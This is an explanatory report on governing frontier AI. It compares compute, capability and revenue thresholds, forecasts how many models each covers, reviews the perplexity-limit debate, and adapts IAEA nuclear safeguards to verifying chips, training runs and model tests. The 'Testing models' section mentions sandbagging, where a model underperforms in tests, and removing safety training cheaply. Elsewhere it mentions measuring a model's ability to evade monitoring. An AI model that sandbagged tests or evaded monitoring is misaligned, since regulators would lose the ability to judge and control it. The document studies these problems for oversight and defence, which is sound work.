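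The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance because it has very many users. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the rules may still apply to a model kept in-house. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

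American rules have used a higher figure. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which might do harm at a much smaller size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>.

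Treaty proposals mostly set lower thresholds. Among those that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, Miotti and Wasil chose 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, the campaigner Tolga Bilge 10<sup>23</sup>, Robert Trager and others 10<sup>24</sup>, and the campaign group PauseAI 10<sup>25</sup>. Miotti and Wasil's threshold would have covered GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that could write passable paragraphs but do little else, which Belfield puts at 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

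Some proposals have several tiers. Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and nobody train them above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. MIRI's draft agreement requires developers to declare runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and accept monitoring. It prohibits runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on an existing model. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about twenty times the draft's 10<sup>24</sup> limit.

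| Rule or proposal | Threshold | What happens above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Risk assessment, incident reports, security | In force |
| California's frontier AI law | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety information, incident reports | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or a cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second | Reports to the US government | No longer in force |
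| MIRI's draft agreement | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, then 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Monitoring, then prohibition | Proposal |
| MIRI's draft agreement | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Chips go to monitored sites | Proposal |

A heavier obligation would ordinarily come with a higher threshold, so that the strictest rules affected the fewest people. MIRI's draft does the opposite by banning training runs ten times smaller than those the EU Act only asks companies to assess. The ban is proportionate only if the danger is as severe as MIRI believes and if small runs could lead to superintelligence as methods improve. A government that doubts either point will find the draft's threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> far too low.

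### Chips, tested capability and company size

A limit on chips covers a developer before it trains anything. MIRI's draft applies to any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. At the 40% efficiency typical of large runs, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. They would reach the draft's declaration threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the prohibited 10<sup>24</sup>. A developer that stayed just under the chip limit therefore could not finish a banned run quickly, at least with today's methods.

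That margin makes coverage very wide. A single server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100, is over the limit, and many universities and ordinary companies have use for one. The threshold in Executive Order 14110 was some 6,000 times as high, covering clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. Any fixed limit will also cover more sites each year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A chip limit also depends on the regulator knowing who holds the chips, which is a matter for inspectors.

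Thresholds based on tested capability are closer to what people fear than thresholds based on computation. If a model can help a novice make a pathogen, it hardly matters how much computation its training used. The leaders who called for an international institution in September 2026 spoke of capability thresholds for this reason. But a developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, and someone may steal a model before governments know what it can do. Belfield notes that governments often learn this only after training, or even after release.

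The tests are also unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score considerably, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has declined to treat its evaluations as certificates of safety. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that can't answer hard questions about biology probably can't help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that answers them well might still be little help in a laboratory. Such tests therefore give a regulator better grounds for exempting a model from obligations than for concluding that it is dangerous.

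Company size is the easiest measure but the least connected to risk. California's law imposes its heavier duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates. This protects small firms, but a laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a powerful model before it has sold much. Revenue alone would also cover large companies, such as supermarket chains, that don't train powerful models. It makes sense for deciding how much paperwork a covered developer can bear, and California uses it only in combination with compute.

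The measures work best in sequence. Training compute can serve as what AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler call an "initial filter", which picks out the few models worth a closer look, and tests can then determine how much regulation each of them needs. The filter has to come early and take little effort to apply. It can be rough, provided that the regulator can also act on a dangerous model that the filter misses.

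### How many models a threshold catches

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected how many. They estimated the world's supply of AI computing power, assumed it would grow about fourfold a year, set aside a share for training, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They ran the projection a thousand times with different assumptions. The table gives the median result and the range that contained 90% of the runs.

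| Threshold | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, total by year's end | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, total by year's end | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, new models that year | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two rows are running totals and the third is a yearly count, so the totals must be converted to compare them. Kumar and Manning's median for the fixed threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> rises from 117 at the end of 2027 to 165 a year later, which means roughly 48 new models in 2028. If reviewing one model takes ten specialists three months, the fixed threshold would require about 120 full-time specialists in 2028, and the moving threshold about 38. People with the right skills are scarce, and AI companies pay them very well, so a regulator using the fixed threshold would probably review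 most models badly.

Public counts support the early part of the forecast. Kumar and Manning expected 45 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2025, with a range of 32 to 64. Epoch AI had counted 33 by the middle of that year, which fits the forecast well enough, especially since it could not rule out another 22. Its list does not extend to 2026, so this year's figures of 77 and 24 are still forecasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately projected about 30 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80. The two medians are close, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears because both teams worked from the same database.

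The 22 doubtful models show that an outsider can't say with confidence who is covered, which is a problem for enforcement. Many developers no longer publish how much compute they use, so Epoch AI often has to infer it from test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models with known compute, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The regulator would have to get the figure from developers and would need a way to check it.

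A threshold that moves with the largest training run keeps the regulator's workload steady, but it can exempt models that are no less dangerous than those it used to cover. Suppose the largest run used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the regulator covers everything within a factor of ten. If another company finishes a run of 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the threshold rises from 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. A new model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have needed a review last week but now needs none. If the largest run were secret, the regulator would make the opposite error, setting the threshold too low and reviewing models that the rule should exempt.

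Kumar and Manning point out that the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute scale or from its position relative to the frontier. Relative position matters for hacking, because last year's best model is less of a threat once defenders have used it to repair their software. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous however many better models exist. A regulator could reasonably use a moving threshold for routine reviews and a fixed threshold, or a capability test, for biological risks.

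### What training compute misses

Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that needed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in early 2023 would need about 10<sup>24</sup> in early 2025 and 10<sup>23</sup> by early 2027. A regulator that wants to keep covering the same capability should therefore lower its threshold. But Epoch AI observes that thresholds may have to rise to stay focused on the cutting edge, and Belfield expects that they will. Both arguments are sound, but a single compute threshold can't both keep covering the same capability and stay focused on the cutting edge.

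The Chinese company DeepSeek provided an example in the winter of 2024–25. Its V3 model uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its main training therefore took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek then trained it further to produce R1, which came close to the best American reasoning models of the time on several tests.

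Training after pretraining exposes a second weakness of compute thresholds. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. A regulator can count the compute used for this, as California's law does, but a unit of compute spent on reinforcement learning may not add as much capability as one spent on pretraining, or may add more. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that once gains come from beyond pretraining, the field becomes more diffuse and harder to regulate. It recommends more transparency and attention to new technical bottlenecks.

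A threshold based on training compute does not count the computation a model uses to answer questions. Many models now work through a problem at length before answering, and giving one a hundred times as much computation per answer can raise its score on a hard mathematics exam from around 20% to around 80%. Two customers with the same model can therefore have quite different capabilities, depending on how many chips they can pay for. This is one argument for monitoring large concentrations of chips as well as training runs.

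In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, which gives the small model much of the large one's skill for a fraction of the computation. DeepSeek did this with R1, producing versions with as few as 1.5 billion weights. The small versions were weaker than R1, and distilled models usually trail the models they are trained on. Distillation therefore lets an unregulated developer follow the frontier closely, but not overtake it, while staying under a threshold.

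### The perplexity proposal and Anthropic's reply

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by a different measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter every time, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. More generally, if the model gives the correct tokens probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub>, its loss is the average of −ln p, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower values of both mean better predictions.

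Developers would promise not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). He did publish OpenAI's figures, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for the company's latest models. These are losses rather than perplexities, and OpenAI measured them on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026).

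Perplexity has a great advantage over training compute because it reflects better methods as well as bigger training runs. If a company learns to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computation, the compute figure falls but the model's perplexity stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a similar comment from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency, which a compute limit misses.

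Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, answered on 4 December with Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The paper published the company's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but identified three drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, and companies can change their measured loss by changing how they train or evaluate. A limit would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be the more dangerous way to make progress.

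His evidence for the first drawback is strong. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137, while its o3 had a worse loss of about 0.902 but scored 149. A limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two.

But those models are fairly old. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing that pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved rapidly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Loss was a poor guide to progress in the years Kaplan's examples come from, but it may be a better one now. OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

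An international regulator would have particular trouble comparing companies. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily solve this with a shared set of test texts. They worry more about cheating. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary English but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once but might miss a subtler one.

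The three, who belong to a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, also fear that companies under a perplexity cap would keep finding better training methods without using them, and that a company that broke the agreement could then apply them all at once. They still support the proposal, if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because they want AI progress to slow now and think a flawed standard can be amended. Kaplan also accepts limits, but he would use several measures together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and the degree to which AI is speeding up AI research. That is probably the right approach for a regulator, although each added measure gives states and companies another number to dispute.

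### Who may revise a threshold, and how fast

Every available measure goes out of date, so the procedure for changing a threshold matters about as much as its initial value. Miotti and Wasil propose that member states review the thresholds at least once a year. Scholefield and colleagues report that Heim and Koessler think revisions might be needed every couple of months. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold itself unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, which they can extend to six. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature has to enact them.

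Treaties are slower, even when their drafters plan for change. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for changing its lists of controlled chemicals without a full amendment. In October 2018, after the Novichok poisonings in England that year, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding this family of nerve agents. The change took effect in June 2020, twenty months later. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year in the compute behind frontier models, and at that rate compute would grow at least tenfold in twenty months.

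States could avoid much of this delay by agreeing on a formula instead of a number. For example, the treaty could set the routine threshold at one-tenth of the largest declared run, and the regulator's technical staff would recalculate it each quarter. The staff could also adjust it for better training methods, using the kind of analysis Epoch AI does to distinguish gains due to software from gains due to added compute. States would vote only on changes to the formula or on anything that extended a prohibition. Governments are unlikely to let an outside body ban new categories of work on its own authority, and companies would put heavy pressure on the staff if they had that power.

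A threshold is probably too low if reviews repeatedly find nothing that calls for any precaution, if the queue of models awaiting review grows, or if universities and small firms make up much of the list of covered developers. It is probably too high if models below it are involved in serious incidents or show dangerous capabilities in tests, so the regulator should regularly test some of those models. Companies will complain within weeks if the threshold is too low, but nobody has the same incentive to report that it is too high, so without these tests the first sign may be an accident. If many models cluster just under the threshold, developers may be hiding dangerous work or only avoiding an expensive form, and the regulator would have to test the models to find out.

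## Verifying and inspecting: what safeguards would involve

A regulator that limits training compute would depend on developers for the figures, and a company or government that is breaking a rule has good reason to lie. The regulator therefore needs verification, which means establishing that a party is keeping an agreed rule by using evidence beyond the party's own word. The IAEA has verified compliance with rules on nuclear material since the early 1960s, and an AI inspectorate could copy some of its methods almost unchanged.

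### How inspectors keep track of nuclear material

Safeguards begin when a government declares to the IAEA the design of each nuclear plant and the material inside it. Inspectors visit to check that the building matches the drawings. The operator divides the plant into "material balance areas", zones in which it can measure everything that enters or leaves. It keeps an account of the material in each area and periodically, often once a year, measures what is actually there.

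The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the equation for comparing the account with the measurement:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose an area starts with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 100 and ships 80. It should then hold 520 kilograms. If the operator finds only 517, then 3 kilograms are unaccounted for.

At a power reactor, the uranium sits in separate fuel assemblies, so there should be no discrepancy between the records and the stocktaking. A plant that handles powders or liquids nearly always has one, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to the inside of the pipes. The agency expects an uncertainty of about 1% at plants that separate plutonium from used fuel. If such a plant handled 800 kilograms of plutonium between two stocktakings, the uncertainty would be 8 kilograms, which the agency treats as enough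 for a bomb. Good accounts alone could not reliably reveal the theft of that much.

Inspectors also take their own measurements, because an operator can falsify the records and leave a dummy in place of a missing item. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a Los Alamos training text, describes three grades of test. A simple radiation reading shows whether an item contains any nuclear material. A more careful reading shows whether the amount is within about 10% of the declared figure, and laboratory analysis of a small sample can detect a difference of about 1%.

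Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor material between visits. If they have measured a container and sealed it, they do not need to measure it again while the seal is intact. They can also seal a crane so that nobody can use it to lift out fuel unnoticed. Cameras record the storage pools, and some send their pictures straight to the agency. A broken seal may indicate theft, or a worker may have damaged it by accident, so inspectors return and measure the material again.

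Analysts then compare what the government declared with what inspectors found and with everything else the agency knows. Krawec (2026) reviews 24 of the agency's tools in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* and credits this comparison for much of the agency's success. One tool is a database that gathers news reports, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day. A government that lies about a plant has to make the lie fit all of this evidence.

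How soon inspectors must notice a loss depends on how quickly someone could turn the missing material into bomb parts. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA set the following deadlines for countries where it has not ruled out secret activities.

| Material | Time needed to make bomb parts | Deadline for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
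| The same, as oxide or another unirradiated compound | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Used fuel gets a longer deadline because it is intensely radioactive and a thief would have to separate the plutonium chemically. The deadline for pure metal is longer than the time needed to make the parts, so a well-prepared government might finish them before the next inspection. The agency accepts longer deadlines in countries where it has found no sign of secret activities.

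### How many items inspectors have to check

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, so they check a random sample. Let N be the number of items, d the number that are missing or fake, and n the number that inspectors check. Any one fake escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so the chance that all d of them escape is about (1 − n/N)<sup>d</sup>. Inspectors decide what chance b they will accept of missing the loss, set the two equal and solve for n:

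n = N(1 − b<sup>1/d</sup>)

Inspectors need to find only one fake to know that something is wrong. In Geist's example, a power station has 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched form. The agency's significant quantity for such uranium is 75 kilograms, so somebody would have to take 15 assemblies to get that much. Checking 5 of the 100 gives inspectors an even chance of finding a fake. For plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the agency normally wants a 90% chance.

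The same formula works for computer chips. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 H100s and inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting that some are missing. The table shows how many chips they must check, and how long the missing chips would take to finish a training run elsewhere at the usual 40% efficiency.

| Chips missing | Checks needed | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
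|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 24 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 230 | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100 | 2,277 | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10 | 20,568 | 8 years | 79 years |

Large losses are easy to notice. If 1% of a site's chips were missing, a team could check the 230 chips needed in a few days, and a site with a million chips would need only one more check. Small losses take far more work to notice, but they matter less because a handful of chips cannot finish a large training run in any useful time.

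The last two columns correspond to the nuclear conversion times. An inspectorate enforcing the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in MIRI's draft agreement would have to notice the loss of 1,000 chips within a month, while one enforcing a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have most of a year. Faster chips would shorten both deadlines.

The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise a fake. If they recognised only half of the fakes they examined, the chance of detecting 1,000 missing chips with 230 checks would fall from 90% to 68%. The formula also assumes that the operator declared every chip. Sampling cannot find undeclared chips, and nuclear inspectors learned the equivalent lesson in Iraq.

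### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited the country's main research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they checked the declared reactor fuel and found it in order. During the same period, Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit.

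The programme came to light after the Gulf War of 1991, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq. A defector had described some of the work. In June, inspectors at a military base near Falluja photographed lorries driving away with large pieces of equipment while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. The equipment was for enriching uranium with electromagnets, a method the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned as inefficient. Few people had expected anyone to revive it. Iraq had been building whole plants for this purpose without declaring them.

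The inspectors' accounts of Iraq's declared fuel balanced, but they did not include the uranium and buildings that Iraq had left undeclared. The IAEA's agreements had always covered all of a country's peaceful nuclear material, declared or not, but in practice inspectors had concentrated on declared sites. In 1993 the agency began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, which led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that a country can sign.

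A country with a protocol must tell the agency about much more than its nuclear material, including its uranium mines, related research and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors may visit more places and take environmental samples there. They wipe a surface with a clean cloth, which a laboratory checks for particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The mix of isotopes in a particle can show that somebody once enriched uranium in the building, even if the machinery is gone.

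Signing is still voluntary. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 182 countries had comprehensive agreements and 137 of these also had protocols. The agency could conclude for only 75 of those 137 that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For another 61, it reached that conclusion only about the declared material.

Even with better powers, inspectors have still learned of secret programmes from other people. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002 and how defectors revealed the Soviet Union's biological weapons. An AI inspectorate should expect to depend on such people too.

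### Counting chips

MIRI sets out three goals for verifying an AI agreement: knowing where the chips are, confirming that they are not carrying out large training runs, and certifying the results of tests on models. The first most resembles nuclear accountancy and is probably the easiest.

Chips are in some ways easier to account for than plutonium. Plutonium can get stuck in pipes, but chips can be counted one by one and each given a serial number, so a data centre's records should match its stock exactly. An operator could still cheat in ways familiar from nuclear plants. It could record chips as broken and move them elsewhere, so inspectors would want to see the broken ones. It could also borrow chips from another site during a visit, which inspectors could counter by visiting both sites on the same day.

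Krawec proposes that developers or data centre operators send a central authority a confidential inventory of their hardware, covering chips, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. She rates the feasibility of this proposal as low, compared with medium for voluntary reporting by AI companies and high for a public database of news, research papers and shipping records.

These ratings mostly reflect how soon work on each tool could start. Researchers could build the database without anyone's permission, but inventories need an authority with the power to demand them, and none exists. A treaty that created a regulator would therefore remove the main obstacle to inventories, the tool Krawec rates lowest. The database could not show that a country was keeping to a limit.

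Finding undeclared chips is harder. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, argues that hardware is a good place to check because frontier AI requires it and large-scale development is detectable. Since few companies make advanced chips, a regulator could begin with the factories' sales records and follow each batch to a data centre. It would still have to trace chips sold before the records began.

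Some of those chips have already gone missing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case in which a network used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At around $30,000 each, that is over 5,000 chips, enough to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about two months if they were all in one place. They would need perhaps 7 megawatts of power, no more than many factories use, so satellite images might not reveal them.

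### Checking what the chips are doing

A complete inventory shows how much computing a country could do, but not whether the chips are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide this problem in two. Inspectors must confirm that operators have described their declared work accurately, and that no undeclared work is going on in known or hidden data centres.

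One way to check declared work is to repeat part of it. During a training run, the developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and records the data and code used between them. Inspectors pick some of these intervals at random and rerun them on computers they trust. If the developer has told the truth, the repeated computation should end with nearly the same weights.

The sampling formula applies here too. Suppose the record has 10,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 100 of them. Inspectors would have to repeat 228 intervals, or about 2% of the original computation, to have a 90% chance of catching at least one false interval. If only 10 were false, they would have to repeat about a fifth of the run for the same chance. A cheating developer might also design data and code to pass such checks, and Baker and colleagues list detecting these fakes as an unsolved problem.

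Even an accurate record may be incomplete. To check for undeclared computation, inspectors could estimate a data centre's total computation from its chips and electricity use, then subtract what the operator has declared. This method works like the nuclear balance equation and has the same weakness. If the estimate for a site with 100,000 H100s were 5% too low, the operator could hide the work of 5,000 chips. Inspectors would need very accurate models of how much power each kind of computation uses, which researchers are still developing.

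Inspectors could also attach devices to the cables between the chips. Training a model on thousands of chips requires them to exchange data constantly, while a model that answers questions usually runs on small groups of chips that exchange much less. This difference is becoming a less useful sign of training because in reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of a model's training, the chips spend a lot of their time generating answers. Inspectors who measured only the volume of traffic could mistake reinforcement learning for ordinary service to customers, so the devices would have to analyse the data itself.

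The most detailed evidence would come from the chips themselves. Many already have security features that check what software they load, and engineers could extend these to keep a protected log of each chip's work. But the log is only as trustworthy as the chip, and neither the American nor the Chinese government would want to rely on a chip designed by a company from the other country. Baker and colleagues think external devices may be the best option for existing chips, since technicians could add some of them without replacing the chips.

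### Testing models

A regulator may also need to know whether a particular model has passed a particular test. Watching the test is not enough, because a developer could submit a harmless model and release a different one. Inspectors can detect this with a cryptographic hash, a short code they calculate from the whole file of weights. Changing even one weight gives a completely different code. Inspectors record the code of the model they test and later compare it with the code of the model customers are using.

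A hash confirms which model inspectors tested, but the test result may still mislead them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) treats sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it could, as an open-ended problem. Nuclear inspectors do not have this problem, because measuring plutonium does not change how it behaves. The paper also lists combinations of models as a problem, because together they may be able to do things that none of them can do alone.

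A developer can also change a model after the test. Each change produces a new code, and companies update their models often, so the regulator would need a rule about which changes require a new test. Even small changes can matter a lot. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

### Which methods are ready

The table combines Krawec's ratings with the assessments of Baker and colleagues.

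| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Public database of news, papers and shipping records | Large projects that nobody declared | Researchers could start now |
| Voluntary reports by developers | Compute use and outside audits | Partly in practice already |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Could start soon, but effect uncertain |
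| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret plans | In use, but hard for other countries to check |
| Chip inventories | Missing chips | Need an authority that can demand them |
| Power sensors and repeated computations | Work that the declaration leaves out | Research |
| Devices on network cables | Undeclared or misdescribed work | Research, and the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Security features in chips | A detailed log of each chip's work | Basic features common, secure logs still research |

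Harack and colleagues similarly judge that nobody could verify rules about data centre computations today, but that governments could after five years of serious effort. The two teams share a co-author, Miles Brundage, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Harack and colleagues expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after five years, because armies won't let rivals examine the devices.

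ChatGPT appeared only four years ago, and the field moves too quickly for a treaty signed in 2027 to wait until 2032 for its first inspections. A realistic agreement would have to start with inventories, interviews and intelligence, and add the technical methods as engineers showed that they worked. It should also set limits that crude methods can check. A ban on moving chips without notice is much easier to enforce at first than a limit on what the chips compute.

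Baker and colleagues argue that their methods would support one another, since a violator would have to defeat all of them. They count six largely independent layers: chip features, network devices, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. But the independence of some layers is doubtful. A police state that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, and one that controls access to the building might interfere with both the sensors and the network devices.

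Whistleblowing also depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Suppose each person involved has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 87% with 200 people but only 18% with 20. If AI systems take over more of the work of building AI, a secret project will need fewer people, and whistleblowing will become less likely to expose it as the danger grows.

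The teams differ over small data centres. Baker and colleagues deal only with projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will learn to spread a training run across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. If that happens, inspectors will have to cover small sites as well, which will make inspections much more expensive and intrusive.

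### Protecting secrets during inspections

Governments have refused inspections before to protect secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal to verify compliance with it out of concern for companies' confidential information. AI companies have more to lose, because the weights of a model that cost billions of dollars to develop might fit on one portable drive, and anyone who copied them would have the finished product.

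To protect commercial secrets, the IAEA can draw a special balance area around a sensitive process if a country asks. Inspectors then measure the material that goes in and comes out without watching the process itself. This works because material that enters must either come out or still be there. But the electricity entering a data centre and the heat leaving it give little indication of which program the chips ran, so a person or a tool has to look inside.

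Harack and colleagues propose using machines to inspect AI development. Rival governments would jointly build and inspect a data centre, perhaps in a neutral country, until each was satisfied that it contained no hidden transmitter or back door. Simple devices in ordinary data centres would record evidence of what the chips were doing, and the shared centre would analyse it. Developers could send encrypted model weights and training records there, and inspectors could send secret test questions. Each side would see only the result, such as whether the model passed.

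Limiting how much information leaves an inspection strongly protects a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, while a certificate that it has passed a test needs perhaps a kilobyte, so a thief who hid stolen weights in the certificates would need two billion of them. Training methods are harder to protect because an engineer can describe a valuable idea in a few paragraphs. An inspector who had read the code could remember the idea, which is another reason to have machines read the code instead.

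None of this equipment exists in a form that the United States and China both trust. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with small trusted computing clusters, pilot projects and prizes for anyone who can defeat the devices. They also warn that inspection systems can concentrate power, especially if the equipment that monitors chips can also switch them off. They would require several parties to approve any shutdown.

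Military work poses the most awkward secrecy problem. A country under comprehensive nuclear safeguards may withdraw material from inspection for a military use that the treaty allows, such as powering a submarine, if it arranges this with the IAEA and promises not to build a bomb. A similar exemption for military data centres would undermine most AI agreements, because the exempt chips could train any model. Harack and colleagues therefore design their system to cover even highly secret uses, but they have not shown that governments would accept it.

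### Where the nuclear analogy breaks

Nuclear material accounting works because taking plutonium reduces the stock. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer's inventory still balances. An inspectorate can therefore keep accounts of chips but not, in the same way, of models. For models, it can only try to make copying difficult and watch for copies in use.

An inspectorate cannot control model weights once they are published, as critics of an IAEA for AI argued in 2023. Gomes proposes building controls into chips to stop them from running certain work without authorisation. These controls might restrain large operators who buy new hardware, but smaller models run on ordinary computers, and hundreds of millions of existing machines have no such controls.

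Computation leaves less evidence than uranium enrichment does. Inspectors can wipe a cloth across a wall and detect enrichment that ended years ago, but a chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks like any other chip once the operator has erased its records. Inspectors who arrive late may have only electricity bills and people's memories to rely on. Continuous monitoring is therefore more important for AI than for most nuclear plants, and a gap of a few weeks in the record is more serious.

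The most fundamental difference between nuclear and AI inspections is what a successful one proves. When inspectors account for all the plutonium, they show that nobody has made it into a bomb, which is what the treaty is meant to prevent. Accounting for all the chips and confirming that no training run exceeded the limit would not prove that AI models are safe, because a model trained within the limit may still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues concede that verifying compliance with a technical rule, such as a limit on compute or test scores, does not show that the rule achieves its purpose. Inspectors can find out whether a developer complied, but whether compliance makes a model safe depends on the people who write the rule.

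## Writing safety standards

The people who write safety rules for AI could borrow the structure of the IAEA's nuclear safety standards, which keeps aims that should last for decades apart from technical advice that soon goes out of date. The agency has published these standards since 1958, beginning with a manual on handling radioactive isotopes, and now has more than a hundred documents, though little of their content applies to AI.

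### How the IAEA writes its standards

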